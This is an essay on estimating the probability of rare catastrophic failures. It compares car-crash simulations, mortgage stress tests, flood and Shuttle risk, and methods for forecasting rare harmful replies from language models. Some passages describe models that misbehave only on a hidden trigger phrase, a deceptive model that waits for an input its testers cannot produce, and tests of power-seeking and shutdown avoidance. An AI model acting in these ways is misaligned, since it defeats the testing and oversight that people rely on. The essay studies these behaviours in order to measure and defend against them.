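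That left 72 crashes. The engineers used police records to work out how each vehicle had been moving, then simulated the crashes. In each run, they replaced one human driver with Waymo's software. In 52 runs, the software replaced the driver whose unexpected manoeuvre had led to the crash, and no collisions happened. In the other 39, it replaced the driver who had to react. It avoided the collision in 82 per cent of these and made it less severe in 10 per cent. The remaining 8 per cent ended much as before, all with another vehicle hitting the Waymo car from behind.

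The perfect score in the first group was partly to be expected, because Waymo builds its cars to obey speed limits and traffic signals, and they cannot be drunk or tired. Replacing a reckless driver with such a car mostly confirms that the car follows its rules. The second group is better evidence, because the software had to escape danger that someone else created.

The study met the first condition for simulation unusually well because it took its situations from real crashes, but this meant relying on an accident record. Scanlon and colleagues warned that these crashes involved human drivers, and that a large fleet of driverless cars might have different ones. For example, a driverless car that brakes suddenly for a harmless plastic bag could cause a kind of collision that does not appear in ten years of police records. The engineers also produced only one outcome for each run, although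 small errors in a reconstructed speed could turn a near miss into a crash.

Waymo's low rate of serious crashes on the road since then is consistent with the simulation's results but does not test them directly, because most of the driving was outside Chandler and used later software. A proper test would have required a forecast of the crash rate, which the study did not make.

### A risk of one in 500,000

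Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy American mortgages from lenders or guarantee them. By the middle of 2008, they owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of home loans, and many investors assumed the government would rescue them if they failed. From 2002 their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), used a simulation to decide how much capital they needed. Each company had to hold enough to survive ten years of heavy mortgage losses and a large change in interest rates, plus another 30 per cent of that amount.

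Stiglitz, Orszag and Orszag (2002), in *Implications of the New Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Risk-based Capital Standard*, estimated how likely such a disaster was. Fannie Mae commissioned the paper, and Joseph Stiglitz had won the Nobel prize in economics the year before. Using interest rates since 1958, they generated three million possible futures. Only 65 began with a fall in interest rates as large as the one in the regulator's scenario, and rates stayed that low for the rest of the ten years in only 18. None of the three million matched the whole scenario.

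They concluded that the probability was below one in 500,000, and that if the companies held the required capital, the risk of default was "effectively zero". On that basis, guaranteeing $1 trillion of the companies' debt would cost the government less than $2 million on average. In September 2008 the government declared both companies insolvent and took control of them. The Treasury eventually gave them $187.5 billion.

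The figure of one in 500,000 may have been right as the probability of the regulator's scenario, which did not happen. The economists treated it as an upper limit on the probability of default. Treating it that way is justified only if the companies would survive anything less severe than that scenario, which depends on the regulator's simulation being right.

Much of the scenario's rarity also came from details that did little to make the companies safer. Interest rates had to move by a certain amount, stay there for nine more years, and keep a particular relationship between short-term and long-term rates. A company that could survive this rare combination could still fail under different, more likely conditions.

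The economists discussed some of these weaknesses, acknowledging that extreme events are hard to analyse and that the regulator's model might leave out something important. Their figures for mortgage losses were annual and went back only to 1983. But they decided that none of this was serious enough to change their conclusion, and allowed for being wrong by a factor of ten.

### What the mortgage model held fixed

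Frame, Gerardi and Willen rebuilt part of the regulator's simulation in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015). The part they rebuilt covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business. They first gave the model the actual house prices and interest rates. This resembles OpenAI's check on calculator hacking, because when the situations are correct, any remaining error must come from how the simulated borrowers respond.

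During the crisis, borrowers defaulted about four to five times as often as the model predicted. The regulator had estimated the model's equations from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated them. In the older data, people who had borrowed more than 90 per cent of a home's value were about four times as likely to default as those who had borrowed less than 60 per cent. By the end of 2008, they were about 16 times as likely. The model also lacked information that lenders had begun to use, such as credit scores.

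The scenario was also too mild. It assumed that house prices would rise by 2 per cent over the first two and a half years, when new loans are at increasing risk of default, and then fall by 11 per cent from their peak. The real fall was about 18 per cent. Frame and colleagues criticise the assumption that prices would rise first, but they do not blame the regulator for failing to foresee a national decline with no precedent in the available data.

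The table shows what better versions of the model would have revealed under the regulator's own scenario. The law required capital of at least 0.45 per cent of the loans the companies guaranteed.

| Version of the model | Expected losses first exceeded 0.45% | Expected losses when the government took over |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Third quarter of 2008 | 0.51% |
| Equations updated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 1.7% |
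| Updated, with credit scores and other information | Near the end of 2007 | 3.7% |

The best version, which used the real fall in house prices as its scenario, would have given a warning almost two years before the takeover. That version depends on hindsight, since nobody in 2006 knew how far prices would fall. But the regulator could have updated the equations at the time.

Even the improved versions implied that the companies could have survived the same collapse two years earlier with no capital at all, which the economists found implausible. This result came from a third assumption, that the companies would take on no new loans during the ten years. More than half of their mortgages that defaulted in 2008 were made in 2006 and 2007, so a simulation run in 2005 could not have included those loans.

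The regulator had official support for leaving out new loans. In *OFHEO's Risk-Based Capital Stress Test* (2002), Congress's auditors at GAO advised against including them because any assumptions about them would be "inherently speculative". But leaving them out meant assuming there would be none, which was much less realistic.

### When a simulation can contradict its designers

OpenAI's designers could be proved wrong by what users said, how the new model replied or what its real rates were, because they chose none of these. The real rates did prove them wrong. The mortgage regulator, however, chose the course of house prices, how borrowers would behave and which loans to count. According to their own reported accounts, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed the regulator's test for 24 quarters in a row, but those results provided almost no information beyond the test's assumptions.

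The regulator had one real check available, which was to compare the defaults its equations implied for ordinary times with the defaults that occurred. Those forecasts were consistently too low for years before the crisis, but the errors were small until late 2006, so they might not have seemed urgent. Changing the model would also have been difficult, because the law required the regulator to publish the test in enough detail for anyone to reproduce it, and the companies had powerful allies in Congress. Frame and colleagues argue that publishing everything turned the test into an exercise in compliance and would have allowed the companies to take risks that the test did not measure well.

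The small errors before 2006 are also a reason for caution about OpenAI's results. A simulation can forecast common misbehaviour fairly well while conditions stay much the same, then fail when they change. OpenAI has checked its forecasts against real outcomes for only three closely related models, over less than five months. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this is not evidence about a model with greatly expanded abilities.

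Nobody can compare a simulated catastrophic failure with a real one until a catastrophe has happened, but developers can check parts of the method beforehand. They can test whether simulated tools respond like real ones, or forecast how often agents will try to get round a restriction and then count the attempts. After a fix, they can replay the same conversations to see whether the misbehaviour has gone, without exposing anyone to it. To estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in these samples, they have to extrapolate from what does appear.

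## Extrapolating from frequent failures to rare ones

A town that has never had a ten-metre flood can still estimate how often one will happen from its records of smaller floods. If floods become rarer in a regular way as they get higher, the town can extend that pattern past the highest flood on record. Some AI researchers hope to use the same method to estimate how often failures will happen that are too rare to appear in tests or replayed conversations.

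Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with such estimates. Statisticians use it to study the tail of a distribution, where the rarest and worst outcomes lie, and mostly ignore the ordinary cases in the middle. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many measurements tends to follow one of only three families of curve, much as the average of many measurements tends to follow a bell curve, almost whatever the measurements are. Statisticians can therefore fit a suitable curve to the highest values without knowing the rest of the distribution.

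### From close calls to crashes

Road engineers apply the theory to near misses. They measure the time to collision, the number of seconds before two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. A crash has a time to collision of zero, so near misses and crashes lie on the same scale. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which engineers keep only the events with times below some threshold, fit a curve to them, and use the curve to estimate the probability of reaching zero.

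Extreme value theory lets road safety researchers estimate the probability that a near miss becomes a crash without counting any crashes. It infers the risk from how much the closeness of near misses varies, whereas older methods multiplied the number of near misses by a fixed ratio, as *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) explains. Songchitruksa and Tarko used the theory in 2006 to link right-angle collisions at urban intersections to the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it.

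Suppose a camera at a junction records 100 close calls under 2 seconds in a month, of which 10 are under 1.5 seconds. If events become ten times rarer with each half-second reduction, there will be about one a month under 1 second and 0.01 a month at zero, or one crash every eight years. But the tail may thin out slightly faster or slower. The table compares three curves that all fit both counts.

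| How the tail thins out | Events under 1 second, per month | Forecast crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly faster | 0.5 | One in 27,000 years |
| Tenfold each half-second | 1 | One in 8 years |
| Slightly slower | 1.5 | One a year |

An engineer with only 100 close calls could not tell which curve was right, because the curves hardly differ where there are data. Yet their crash forecasts differ by a factor of 27,000.

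Engineers can check a forecast against recorded crashes because they did not use those crashes to make it. A single junction provides only a weak test. Two crashes in three years, for example, are compatible with a true rate anywhere from one crash in 12 years to more than two a year, so a useful check needs many junctions or a long wait.

### A straight line through ten scores

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an equivalent of time to collision for chatbots. A single reply either contains dangerous instructions or does not, so it doesn't show how close the query came to getting them. But chatbots generate their words partly at random, and a query that the model refuses a thousand times may get a harmful answer on the next attempt. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, call the probability that a query produces a given behaviour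 its *elicitation probability*. If the model refuses two queries, the one with the higher elicitation probability came closer to getting a harmful answer.

The method turns each query's elicitation probability, p, into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The researchers then take the ten highest scores in the sample and fit a straight line to them:

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

Here ψ is the score that one query in n exceeds, and a and b are the slope and intercept of the line. To forecast the worst query among 90,000, they set n to 90,000 and solve for ψ.

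The rule is simpler if the probability is written as 1 in 10^k. Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, k shrinks by the same proportion. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The tenth-highest elicitation probability, which about one query in 100 exceeds, is 1 in a million, so k is 6. The highest is 1 in 10,000, so k is 4. That is a drop of a third, and the forecast assumes that k will fall by a third again with each further tenfold increase in queries.

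| Number of queries | k | Elicitation probability of the worst query | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.8 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

If the developer had sent each of the 1,000 queries once, it would almost certainly have seen no harmful reply. But according to the forecast, a set of 100,000 queries will probably include one that would produce a harmful reply if someone sent it about 60 times.

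The forecast depends heavily on a few queries. For simplicity, the line in the example passes through only two points. If the highest probability in the sample had been about a third as high, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been 1 in 340, and if that probability had been about three times as high, the forecast would have been 1 in 16. Fitting the line to ten points reduces this problem but does not remove it, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts are sensitive to which queries are in the sample.

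### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, then compared them with the worst query in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. These models all date from 2024, and the forecasts may not be as accurate for today's models.

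The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. It was too low 34 per cent of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72 per cent of the time. A forecast that is too high is usually the safer mistake for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

The average error over all the forecasts was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. Since 72 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the other 28 per cent must have been wrong by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. The average error fell from a factor of about 100 with samples of 100 queries to about 22 with samples of 1,000.

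Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of getting at least one harmful reply if each query is sent once. This chance can be high even when no single query is likely to get a harmful reply. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful reply, the chance of at least one is 63 per cent. When they extrapolated from 1,000 queries to as many as 500,000, their forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 20 on average.

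The method did better on multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The researchers varied the instructions that set up the model's role, then forecast how likely the model would be to choose the misaligned answer under the worst instructions. When no instructions in the sample had made that answer the more likely one, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. Some of these probabilities were probably already fairly high, though, which left less room for error because a probability cannot exceed 1. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may also be a poor guide to what it does as an agent.

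Jones and colleagues expect that forecasting for billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation. That seems optimistic, because going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase, and their experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase. They also chose their family of curves partly by analogy with how models improve during training, so the main reason to trust the straight line is that it worked over the range they tested.

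### Measuring the probabilities directly

To save computing power, most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information. A model can give the same information in many other ways, so that probability is only a rough measure of the danger. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure the probability of any harmful reply using less computing power.

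The researchers oversample harmful replies and then correct for it, a technique called *importance sampling*. They adjust a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that gives harmful replies much more often. Suppose the original model answers a query harmfully once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version does so half the time. In the simplest case, each harmful reply is 5,000 times as likely to come from the unsafe version, so they count it as 1/5,000 of a reply. If 250 of 500 replies are harmful, the estimate is 250 ÷ 5,000 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. If they had taken 500 replies from the original model instead, they would have had a 95 per cent chance of seeing no harmful ones.

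In tests on small open models, this method gave about the same results as ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The researchers checked it against 10,000 ordinary replies per query and found that a single reply can be misleading. When they took only Llama-3.1-8B's most likely reply, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests. Over 10,000 attempts at each request, it answered 74 per cent of them harmfully at least once.

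The wording of a request also mattered a great deal. The researchers had another model reword each request in 25 ways without trying to trick the target. Phi-4's chance of answering one request about spreading xenophobia was about 1 in a million with the original wording, but 19 per cent with the most dangerous rewording. A developer who measures this chance very precisely for one wording may still badly misjudge it for the topic as a whole.

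Angell and colleagues then used 30 per cent of the reworded requests to forecast the worst cases among the other 70 per cent, and the forecasts were close. This was a much easier test than Jones and colleagues', because the second group was only a little over twice as large as the first and probably contained rewordings of the same requests. The work therefore improves the measurements used in forecasts, but it provides little evidence that forecasts can extrapolate further.

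The method requires access to the model's internal workings, so outsiders cannot use it on most commercial models. It has not yet been tried on reasoning models or long conversations. The estimate may also be too low if the unsafe version rarely produces the kind of harm that the original would.

### Estimating from the network's internals

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, has the more ambitious aim of estimating the probability of a catastrophic output without finding any input that causes one. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) gives the example of an AI engineering assistant that must never suggest building a doomsday device. If the inputs that would make it do so are rare enough, a red team could search for years and find none.

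A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer produces a set of numbers called activations. Researchers might be able to use these to work out how a catastrophic output would arise. Suppose such an output requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active on 1 per cent of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability is (1/100)^20, or 1 in 10^40, which is too small to measure by sampling. But the features may not be independent, just as reactor parts may not fail independently. If a single hidden cause switched on all 20 once in a million inputs, the true probability would be at least one in a million.

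Wu and Hilton (2024) argue in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that estimating an output's probability can be easier than finding an input that produces it, so this approach could succeed where searching fails. Their example is a hash function, which scrambles any input into a fixed-length string of digits. Finding an input that produces a chosen string is practically impossible with a good hash function, but anyone can estimate the string's probability by treating the output as random.

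They tested the idea on language models with one, two and four layers, tiny compared with today's chatbots. The "failure" was a harmless event in which the model chose a particular token (a word or part of a word) as the next one in a random string of text. The researchers picked tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, which they had measured by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

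Their best method based on the model's internals splits each recorded set of activations into two parts, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns about 65,000 real examples into about 4 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the token. It did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling, which searches for inputs that make the token more likely.

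That ranking partly reflects how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. Before scoring, they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026) avoided this adjustment in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and found that importance sampling often estimated a probability of zero for the rarest tokens.

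Parulekar and Liu also proposed a method that estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. A probability of about 1 in a billion is equivalent to 30 successive steps that each have a probability of one half, which is easy to measure. Starting from typical activations, the method keeps those closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. Its estimates were less biased than those of Wu and Hilton's method, which tended to overestimate. But when the scoring penalised underestimates heavily, that bias gave the older method the better score. Both methods can count activations that no real text would produce.

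Parulekar and Liu used the same small models, and say that nobody has tested whether their results hold for modern ones. The Alignment Research Center has since developed a method that needs no samples. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) calculates the average output of simple, untrained networks from their structure, with much less computing than sampling requires. This is mathematical progress, but the Center had warned in 2024 that treating a trained network as a random one would give a terrible estimate of its risk, because training is what might make it dangerous.

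### When the rare failure has a different cause

Fitting a tail works only if the rare failure is a more extreme case of the common ones. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* describes this as assuming that the process is smooth enough to extrapolate to levels nobody has observed. The assumption is reasonable for many crashes, since braking half a second later can turn a close call into a collision. It is much less reasonable for crashes where the driver falls asleep, because there may be no close calls beforehand.

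Suppose a town has 100 years of river levels, and every flood in them came from heavy rain. Forecasters fit a curve to these floods and estimate that water will come over the town's wall once in 10,000 years. But about once in 500 years, a landslide blocks the valley upstream. When the blockage bursts, the water always comes over the wall. A 100-year record has an 82 per cent chance of including no such flood. The true risk of water coming over the wall is 21 times the forecast. A better curve would not help, because the measurements contain no information about landslides.

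The same can happen with a language model. Imagine a test of 1,000 queries in which the tenth-highest elicitation probability is 1 in 10^12 and the highest is 1 in 10^10. By the straight-line rule, the worst of a million queries should have a probability of about 1 in 600,000. But suppose the model has also learned to misbehave whenever a query contains a certain phrase, which appears in one query in a million. There is a 99.9 per cent chance that the sample doesn't contain the phrase, in which case the ten scores fit the line just as well. A million real queries have a 63 per cent chance of containing it at least once, and the model would then be certain to misbehave.

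Someone who knows about a second cause can estimate its rate separately and add it to the rate of the first. The town could ask a geologist about landslides. This doesn't help with a cause nobody has thought of.

Jones and colleagues' results do not show whether rare failures have separate causes, because the same model, following the same instructions, wrote the queries for both the samples and the larger sets. The researchers did not study cases where real users ask different things from the people who tested the model, or where attackers change their approach after a refusal. Their results support the assumption for more queries of the same kind, which helps predict ordinary misuse as a product's audience grows.

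Studying a network's internals could in principle do better, because whatever makes a model respond to the phrase must be in the network even when the phrase is absent. The methods tested on language models so far cannot fully use this fact, because they fit their estimates to activations from sampled text, and the mechanism may never have been active in those samples. The Alignment Research Center also acknowledges a harder case, in which a deceptive model waits for a particular input that it expects to meet in the real world. If the testers do not know about that input and cannot produce it, their estimate may leave it out. The Center hopes eventually to use all the information the model has about its future inputs, but it has no working method yet.

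Catastrophic AI failures also lack the common scale that makes the traffic method possible. Engineers can measure how many seconds each close call was from a crash. Nobody knows how to place a mistaken visa application, the break-in at Hugging Face and a permanent loss of control on one scale. Jones and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing a behaviour in advance and forecasting only how often it will occur. Their method can estimate how often a model will give out dangerous instructions, but not how likely those instructions are to lead to a disaster.

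## Risk models and expert judgement

A chatbot's dangerous instructions could lead to a disaster only if somebody followed them correctly, obtained everything they require and avoided being caught, and nobody has counted how often people do all three.

When there are no past accidents to count, analysts build a risk model. They break one path to harm into steps, give each step a probability based on tests, comparable events or experts' opinions, and combine the probabilities, much as reactor engineers do with event trees. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that AI developers mostly stop at measuring what their models can do. A chatbot's score on a test of hacking ability is only one input to a risk model, because the damage also depends on who misuses that ability, how often and against whom.

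### A ransomware estimate, number by number

SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing AI risk, has built nine such models of cyber attacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, set out the starting figures for one of them in full. It concerns ransomware, in which criminals lock or steal a company's data and demand payment. The model covers one type of criminal group attacking small and medium-sized companies, and begins by assuming that AI gives the criminals no useful help:

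10 groups × 200 attempts each × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Here 0.064 is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $0.8 million is the damage if it does. SaferAI took some of these numbers from other people's counts and surveys and estimated the rest using judgement.

| Number | Value | Where it came from | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | A few industry figures, joined by assumptions | Mostly judged |
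| Attempts per group per year | 200 | A compromise between three rough calculations | Judged |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | Nine probabilities multiplied together | Judged |
| Victim's recovery cost | $650,000 | A survey of companies | Borrowed |
| Average ransom, counting victims who pay nothing | $165,000 | Two industry sources, with an adjustment | Borrowed and adjusted |

To estimate the number of groups, the team started from a report that one large ransomware gang had 193 affiliates, the partners who carry out its attacks. It assumed 150 affiliates for each of the three biggest gangs and 50 for each of five others, or 700 in total. It guessed that about 200 of these were groups of the right type, then multiplied by 40 per cent for target size, 40 per cent for extortion method and 29 per cent for how they break in. The break-in figure came from a survey, and the extortion figure was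 the most usable of several that conflicted. The team thought the number of groups could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 40.

Murray and colleagues estimated the number of attempts per year in three ways. An estimate of how much work ten people can do gave 150, past successes suggested 350, and a guess about how often a gang needs a payout to stay motivated gave 400. They chose 200 because they put more weight on the first figure. The second figure assumes that 10 per cent of attempts succeed. With the model's own success rate of 6.4 per cent, it would have been about 550.

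The chance of success is the least certain part. An attack can fail at nine points, and the team gave the criminals between a 50 and a 90 per cent chance of getting past each one. About 1 attempt in 900 would succeed if all nine probabilities were at the low end of the team's ranges, and 43 per cent would if all were at the high end. If the errors were independent, the nine estimates would be unlikely to all be too high or all too low. But misjudging how well small companies defend themselves could make them all wrong in the same direction.

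The team did check its figures against one outside number, the reported $813 million in ransom payments worldwide in 2024. Its figures imply that these ten groups collect about $20 million a year in ransoms, which scales up to $600 million for the 3,000 or so people it thought were carrying out such attacks. The rough match is encouraging, but the check would miss two errors that cancelled out, such as twice as many attempts with half the chance of success. The check is also possible only because ransomware is common, and a model of an unprecedented failure would have no worldwide total to be compared with.

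### Asking experts what AI would change

Murray and colleagues next estimated how these numbers would change if the criminals had AI systems of different abilities. They defined each level of ability by the hardest task a system could solve on one of two public hacking tests. The best measured results available to the team were 55 per cent of tasks on one test and 12.5 per cent on the other. But no data link scores on either test to the number or success of real attacks, so the team had to ask experts to estimate that link.

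Of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached, nine agreed to take part. Each estimated ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, which made 50 sets of answers per person. Each set included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between the lowest and highest. The experts then discussed each other's reasoning and answered again, following a version of the Delphi method, a common way of collecting expert judgement.

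The answers show how hard the task was. One expert's figure for attackers with AI was a third of the starting figure without it. Another gave the same answer for every level of ability. The experts disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers, and their disagreement grew as the imagined AI became more capable. Experts should have been less confident the further they were from the group's average, but for some the two were almost unrelated.

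Because experts' time is expensive, the team replaced them in the other eight scenarios with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five different specialists. On the ransomware scenario, its probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but its quantity estimates were up to 70 per cent lower. The increases in total risk implied by the two sets of answers could differ by more than a factor of ten. The language model's answers gave a 90 per cent probability that yearly damage from ransomware, with the best AI of the time, would be between about $9 million and $1.7 billion.

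In two of the nine scenarios, giving criminals AI reduced the expected damage. The language model's explanation was that unreliable tools would hinder skilled attackers, which is possible. But its ranges also tended to be narrower than those in the starting figures, which cut off the worst outcomes and lowered the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They hope that publishing the numbers will let experts see where they disagree, and the method seems well suited to that.

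### Attacks that have never happened

The ransomware model adjusts a known amount of crime. If an attack has never happened, the starting number of attackers is zero, and no multiplier will change that. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that someone then has to choose an absolute number without a baseline, and that a threat nobody has thought of would need a different method.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) accepts that early models of risks such as loss of control will have to rely heavily on experts, and notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also uses expert judgement. The procedures are comparable, but nuclear experts can draw on long records of how pumps and valves fail, while experts on loss of control have little data of that kind.

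*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on the missing scenarios. It proposes that one team keep writing detailed stories of AI catastrophes while insurance underwriters, working separately, estimate the probability and cost of each. The proposal is modelled on an exercise in which the US government asks insurers what they would lose if a radioactive car bomb exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta. This approach would probably reveal some overlooked dangers. However, insurers in the Atlanta exercise estimate only their losses if the bomb goes off, which they can work out from the policies they have sold. They have no similar source for the probability of an AI catastrophe.

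### Space Shuttle estimates before and after Challenger

NASA's Space Shuttle is one of the few cases where people made such judgements about a new machine and later learned how wrong they were. According to collectSPACE, when the fleet began flying, managers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at 1 in 100,000 per flight, and engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. Accounts of the official figure vary, and the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* reports a NASA director as saying that the agency's estimate before the Challenger accident was 1 in 10,000.

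The Shuttle flew 135 missions. NASA lost Challenger on the 25th, in 1986, and Columbia on the 113th, in 2003. The table shows how surprising this record would be under each estimate.

| Estimated chance of loss per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of two or more losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.35 | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0135 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00135 | 1 in 1.1 million |

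The engineers were about right on average, but even they seem to have been too optimistic about the early flights. NASA later calculated that the risk of losing the shuttle had been 1 in 9 on each of the first nine missions and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, the last of which was Challenger's. *Shuttle Risk Progression* explains that analysts produced these estimates by taking an up-to-date risk model, which drew on everything NASA had learned from 30 years of flying, and applying it to the earlier missions. At those rates, NASA had only a 7 per cent chance of completing the 24 flights before Challenger without a loss, so either it was lucky or the estimates are somewhat too high. Those 24 successful flights could not have ruled out such a high risk, because by the rule of three they put the upper bound at about 1 in 8.

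NASA also had few calculated risk estimates to check its managers' optimism against. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster*, the agency relied mainly on a method that ranks possible failures by how bad their worst consequences would be, and made only limited use of probabilities.

After the Challenger disaster, a contractor estimated the risk of losing a space shuttle at 1 in 78 per flight. When the fleet had flown 74 times, FlightGlobal reported later estimates of 1 in 248 from the same contractor and 1 in 120 from NASA. One of the remaining 61 flights ended in disaster. The chance of at least one loss in 61 flights was 22 per cent by the contractor's later estimate and 40 per cent by NASA's, so the record hardly helps to choose between them. A few accidents are enough to discredit an estimate of 1 in 100,000, but it takes far more to decide whether the risk is 1 in 100 or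 1 in 250.

*Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (Cross and Vesely, 2018) found that new rockets had failed in their early flights significantly more often than risk assessments predicted. The assessments usually describe a mature rocket, after testing and flying have exposed many of its faults. AI developers should likewise expect to underestimate the risk of a new model if they base their estimate on the behaviour of one they have already spent months correcting.

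### When the calculation itself may be wrong

The managers' figure deserved suspicion even before Challenger, because it was so small. Ord and colleagues give a formula for their point that a calculated risk holds only if the argument behind it is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

X is the catastrophe, and A means the argument is sound. In the paper's example, the calculated risk, P(X | A), is one in a billion. The chance that the argument is flawed is one in a thousand, and so is the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed, so the overall risk is just over one in a million.

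Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone at NASA had thought the managers' reasoning was 90 per cent likely to be right, and that the risk was 1 in 50 if it was wrong. That person, despite mostly believing the managers, should have put the overall risk at about 1 in 500, or 200 times the managers' figure.

Ord and colleagues say an argument can fail because its theory is wrong, its model of the particular case is wrong, or its arithmetic contains a mistake. They found that mistakes are common enough to matter. One statistical study estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospital staff get a drug dose wrong 1 to 2 per cent of the time. Based on such figures, Ord and colleagues considered 1 error in 1,000 simple calculations a reasonable guess for risk analysts. At that rate, an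 analysis with 100 independent calculations has nearly a 10 per cent chance of containing an error, though many errors would not change the conclusion much.

A second argument can reduce this problem if it is independent of the first. In the one-in-a-billion example, two independent arguments would both be flawed only once in a million cases, and the overall risk would fall to about two in a billion. But if there were a 1 in 10,000 chance that both relied on the same false assumption, the risk would rise to about one in 10 million.

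Ord and colleagues point out that when a risk estimate is very close to zero, nearly any other value is higher, so a flawed argument is more likely to have underestimated the risk than overestimated it. The formula therefore gives strong reason to doubt a developer who claims that the chance of catastrophe is one in a billion, but it hardly affects an estimate of 3 per cent, which could be wrong in either direction. It also needs a probability of catastrophe if the argument fails, and that can only be a guess.

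### Narayanan and Kapoor against extinction forecasts

Estimates of a few per cent are common in arguments about human extinction from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not act on these estimates. They accept that the estimates may be useful to researchers and companies. But a government that restricts what people can do owes them a justification, and Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can provide one in only three ways.

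An *inductive* estimate comes from similar events in the past. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but extinction by AI has no close precedent. Forecasters have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these provides information about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

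A *deductive* estimate comes from a reliable theory of how the event would happen. Physics lets astronomers make such estimates for asteroid impacts, as in Bostrom's meteor example. The future of AI depends on inventions and on what governments do, and we have no comparable theory of either.

Forecasters are left with *subjective* estimates, based on their own judgement. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which people spent months trying to change each other's minds about such risks, but few changed their views. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent. The median among superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting other events, was 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures very close to zero.

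The objections to inductive and deductive estimates are convincing against claims to have calculated the risk of extinction precisely. They are weaker against risk models of smaller failures, such as an AI system damaging a power grid, because some of the steps leading to such a failure have happened before. The objection to subjective estimates depends on whether a forecaster's record on other questions is a reason to trust their estimates of extinction risk.

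### Whether a good record helps

Defenders of forecasting suggest scoring people on questions that will be answered soon, then giving more weight to those who do well. People can forecast some one-off events usefully. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined estimate of the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34 per cent in mid-December 2021 to 70 per cent by 11 February 2022, two weeks before the invasion. A single success proves little, but over hundreds of questions, events that a good forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance should happen about 70 per cent of the time.

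Narayanan and Kapoor reply that overestimating the probability of very unlikely events barely changes a forecaster's score. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1 per cent. They calculate that, under a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that the first would score better. They conclude that nobody could detect this kind of exaggeration in practice.

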